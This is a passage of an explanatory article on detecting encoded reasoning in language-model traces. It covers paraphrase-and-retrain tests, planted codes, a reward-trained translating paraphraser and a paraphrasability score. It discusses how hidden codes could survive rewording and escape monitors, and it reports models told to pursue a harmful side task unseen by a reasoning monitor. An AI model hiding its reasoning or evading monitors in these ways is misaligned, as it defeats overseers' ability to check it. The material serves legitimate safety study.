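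The two student models did about equally well on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each question. Anthropic concluded that anything the paraphrasing removed did not contribute meaningfully to the model's performance, and that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical traces.

The second conclusion follows less directly than the first, because Claude Sonnet 4, which did the paraphrasing, is related to the model that wrote the traces. If Claude models shared a convention that outsiders missed, Sonnet 4 might copy it or decode it into plain English. Either way, the second student would do well even though the original traces contained wording that people couldn't follow. In discussing the earlier test, Roger thought it very unlikely that the paraphraser had recognised and kept a code, but agreed that other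 paraphrasers would be worth trying. Using one from another company would largely settle the matter.

The result has other limits. A competition paper has few questions, and repeated attempts add only limited evidence, so the test could miss a small effect. The transcripts contained no tool use. The test was expensive, so Anthropic ran it on a version of the model from before the end of training. Anthropic expects the released version to give a similar result, since most of the reinforcement learning had already happened and a code would probably develop gradually.

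In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. They also criticised the method in detail.

### How either result can mislead

A trace may contain a code even if both students do equally well. Some codes can survive rewording, particularly if they depend on the text's meaning rather than its phrasing. Or paraphrasing may remove the code, but the student trained on the originals never learns to use it. The writer may have developed the code during long reinforcement learning, while the student sees only some thousands of examples. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports that models have more difficulty learning to reason inside innocent-looking text than learning to hide a message or to reason in openly strange text. Students may therefore fail to learn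 reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, which is the kind of code monitors most need to find.

Suppose a writer scores 80% with the help of a code and would score 65% without it. If the code is too hard for the students, the one trained on the original traces and the one trained on the translations might both score 60%, and the test would show no gap. The 20-point difference between the writer and the student trained on the originals would be a warning sign, though a student with less training could also fall short for ordinary reasons. A stronger safeguard, as in a decoding test, is to run the whole test on a separate batch of traces with a planted code.

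A code may also have helped the writer find solutions during its own training without being needed afterwards. The students start from finished solutions, so they may never need that help. Equal scores would then correctly show that the students don't need the code, but not that the writer learned without it.

Accuracy can also fall for harmless reasons. A paraphraser may drop real steps or write in a style that is harder for the base model to imitate. Roger tried to limit both problems by asking for common formatting and leaving out the roughly one in ten traces whose length changed by more than a quarter. In an extra experiment, the paraphraser worked on separate pieces of each trace, and students did slightly worse. But Roger didn't apply the length filter in that experiment, and the paraphrases were less consistent in style, which could explain the difference without a code.

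Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing preserved the content of their loan summaries. They used one paraphraser with instructions adapted from Roger's and a second told to disrupt every possible hidden signal. A model compared 600 originals with each paraphraser's versions and judged that the first had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the second in 84%.

Some of the errors were serious. The aggressive paraphraser turned 12 years of employment into a decade and a half, and annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. To test whether such errors mattered, the researchers gave a reader the original and rewritten versions of 2,000 summaries that contained no code.

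| Summaries | Accuracy overall | On loans to accept | On loans to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Gentle paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The drop was three points overall but eight points on loans that should be rejected. Vague wording had left out the high expenses and negative cash flow that justified rejecting them. An investigator who saw only the eight-point drop could easily have mistaken it for the loss of a code.

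The gentler paraphraser did little damage to the content but fully removed only one of six planted codes. The aggressive one weakened more of the codes but also lost real content. Anwar and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing and retraining is a poor way to test for encoded reasoning. This seems too strong for mathematics, because they had deliberately taught the model these codes, and loan summaries leave more room for a slanted account than a calculation does. They acknowledge both points. Their results show that an investigator has to check the paraphraser before relying on this method.

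### A paraphraser trained to translate

An ordinary paraphraser isn't trained to preserve or remove codes, so Anwar and colleagues trained one to close the gap between two readers of the coin-flip traces, the Receiver and the Sentinel. The model with four codewords wrote the traces and also served as the Receiver. The Sentinel was the model that had learned ordinary English traces. The paraphraser was a third model of the same size, instructed to remove codewords without inventing a story or adding information.

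For each trace, the calculation of the reward uses 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *d* be a reader's result without the trace, *e* its result with the paraphrase, and *b* the Receiver's result with the original. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward has two parts:

gap reward = −[(*e*(Receiver) − *d*(Receiver)) − (*e*(Sentinel) − *d*(Sentinel))]

drop penalty = −max(0, *b* − *e*(Receiver))

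The table works this out for a puzzle that neither reader solves without the trace and that the Receiver solves with the original.

| What the paraphraser does | Receiver | Sentinel | Gap reward | Drop penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the code in place | Right | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Erases the content | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Translates the code | Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

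Without the drop penalty, erasing the content would get the same reward as translating it, because two readers who have learned nothing have no gap between their scores. With the penalty, erasing the content gets the same reward as leaving the code alone. Translation gets a higher reward than either because it raises the Sentinel's score without lowering the Receiver's.

The researchers trained a second paraphraser with the drop penalty but no gap reward. It could avoid every penalty by copying the trace unchanged, and it did not close the gap. Only the paraphraser with the gap reward made the traces much more useful to the Sentinel while keeping them useful to the Receiver, and it removed nearly all of the gap.

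The reward has two loopholes. A paraphraser that worked out the answer itself and wrote it in plain English would also score 0 in the example, so translators A and C would get the same reward. The penalty also applies only when a right answer becomes wrong, so the paraphraser can correct the writer's mistakes without being penalized, which is a defect in a tool meant to show what the writer was thinking. The instructions forbade inventions, but an investigator would still want to check that wrong traces stay wrong after translation.

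The code was also very simple. The method needs a Sentinel, a copy of the writer and many problems with known answers. A paraphraser trained on coin flips may not help with "scoreboard". Still, this training rewards much of what reviewers want from a translator, and nobody has to know the code in advance.

### A quicker score, without retraining

Liu and colleagues give the paraphrase straight back to the writer, which takes far less computing than training students. They compare the probability *p* that the model gives its answer after the original trace with the probability *q* after a paraphrase:

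paraphrasability = (log *q* − log *p*) / −(log *q* + log *p*)

The formula is the one they use for deleting a trace, with the sign reversed. A score near 0 means rewording made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as *q* approaches zero. The score can be misleading when the model is very confident, as these invented values show.

| *p*, original | *q*, paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.83 |
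| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.91 |

The first score is nearly as bad as the last, although the model in the first row would still give the same answer nine times out of ten. Anyone using the measure should also report the two probabilities.

To test the score, Liu and colleagues trained versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle: date calculations, making a string of binary digits alternate, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. One version learned from 5,000 ordinary traces for each kind of puzzle. An encoded version learned from the same traces, with the numbers and technical words replaced using a fixed codebook. Two other versions had different faults. One reasoned about an unrelated problem, and the other justified an answer already given in the prompt.

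As training went on, the score distinguished the encoded version from the ordinary one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, and using Gemini 2.0 Flash instead gave similar scores. Neither is an OLMo model, so this test avoids the problem of a paraphraser that shares OLMo's writing habits.

The signal was clearest at early checkpoints and tended to fade later, especially on the grid puzzles. Liu and colleagues also had trouble teaching the code without losing accuracy, which may partly explain this odd pattern. A developer who tested only at the end of training might miss a code that tests at earlier checkpoints would have revealed.

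In the quick test, unfamiliar text can lower a model's score even when nothing is hidden, which is the weakness that led Roger to train students. To allow for this, an investigator can have the same paraphraser rewrite ordinary traces that the model can already use, and measure how far the score falls. A much larger fall on the trace being tested suggests that its exact wording matters.

Even then, the score depends on what the paraphraser understands, so the same encoded trace could fail the test with one paraphraser and pass it with another. GPT-4o-mini didn't have the codebook, so it was likely to garble the codewords. A paraphraser with the codebook could have turned them back into numbers, and the model might have answered as well as before.

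### Wording the result

If a model passes this test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the developer can say that students trained from this base model did about as well on these mathematics problems without whatever this paraphraser removed. If the paraphraser is an outsider and has removed a planted code in a trial run, the developer can also say that a code of that kind probably wasn't contributing much. Neither conclusion applies to coding, long tasks with tools or a later version of the model.

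Passing the test also doesn't show that the traces reveal the model's intentions. In a separate test, Anthropic told its models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. A model doesn't need a code to leave something out or to give a respectable reason for a choice it made on other grounds, so both would remain after any paraphrase.

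After a failed test, the developer can say that the rewriting removed or damaged something useful. It is too early to call this a code until someone has checked a sample of paraphrases against the originals for missing steps and changed numbers, and a second paraphraser has produced a similar drop in performance. If the drop persists, the next step is to give the original traces to a copy of the model and to well-matched outsiders. Even if the copy understands them better than the outsiders do, the cause could be a harmless dialect.
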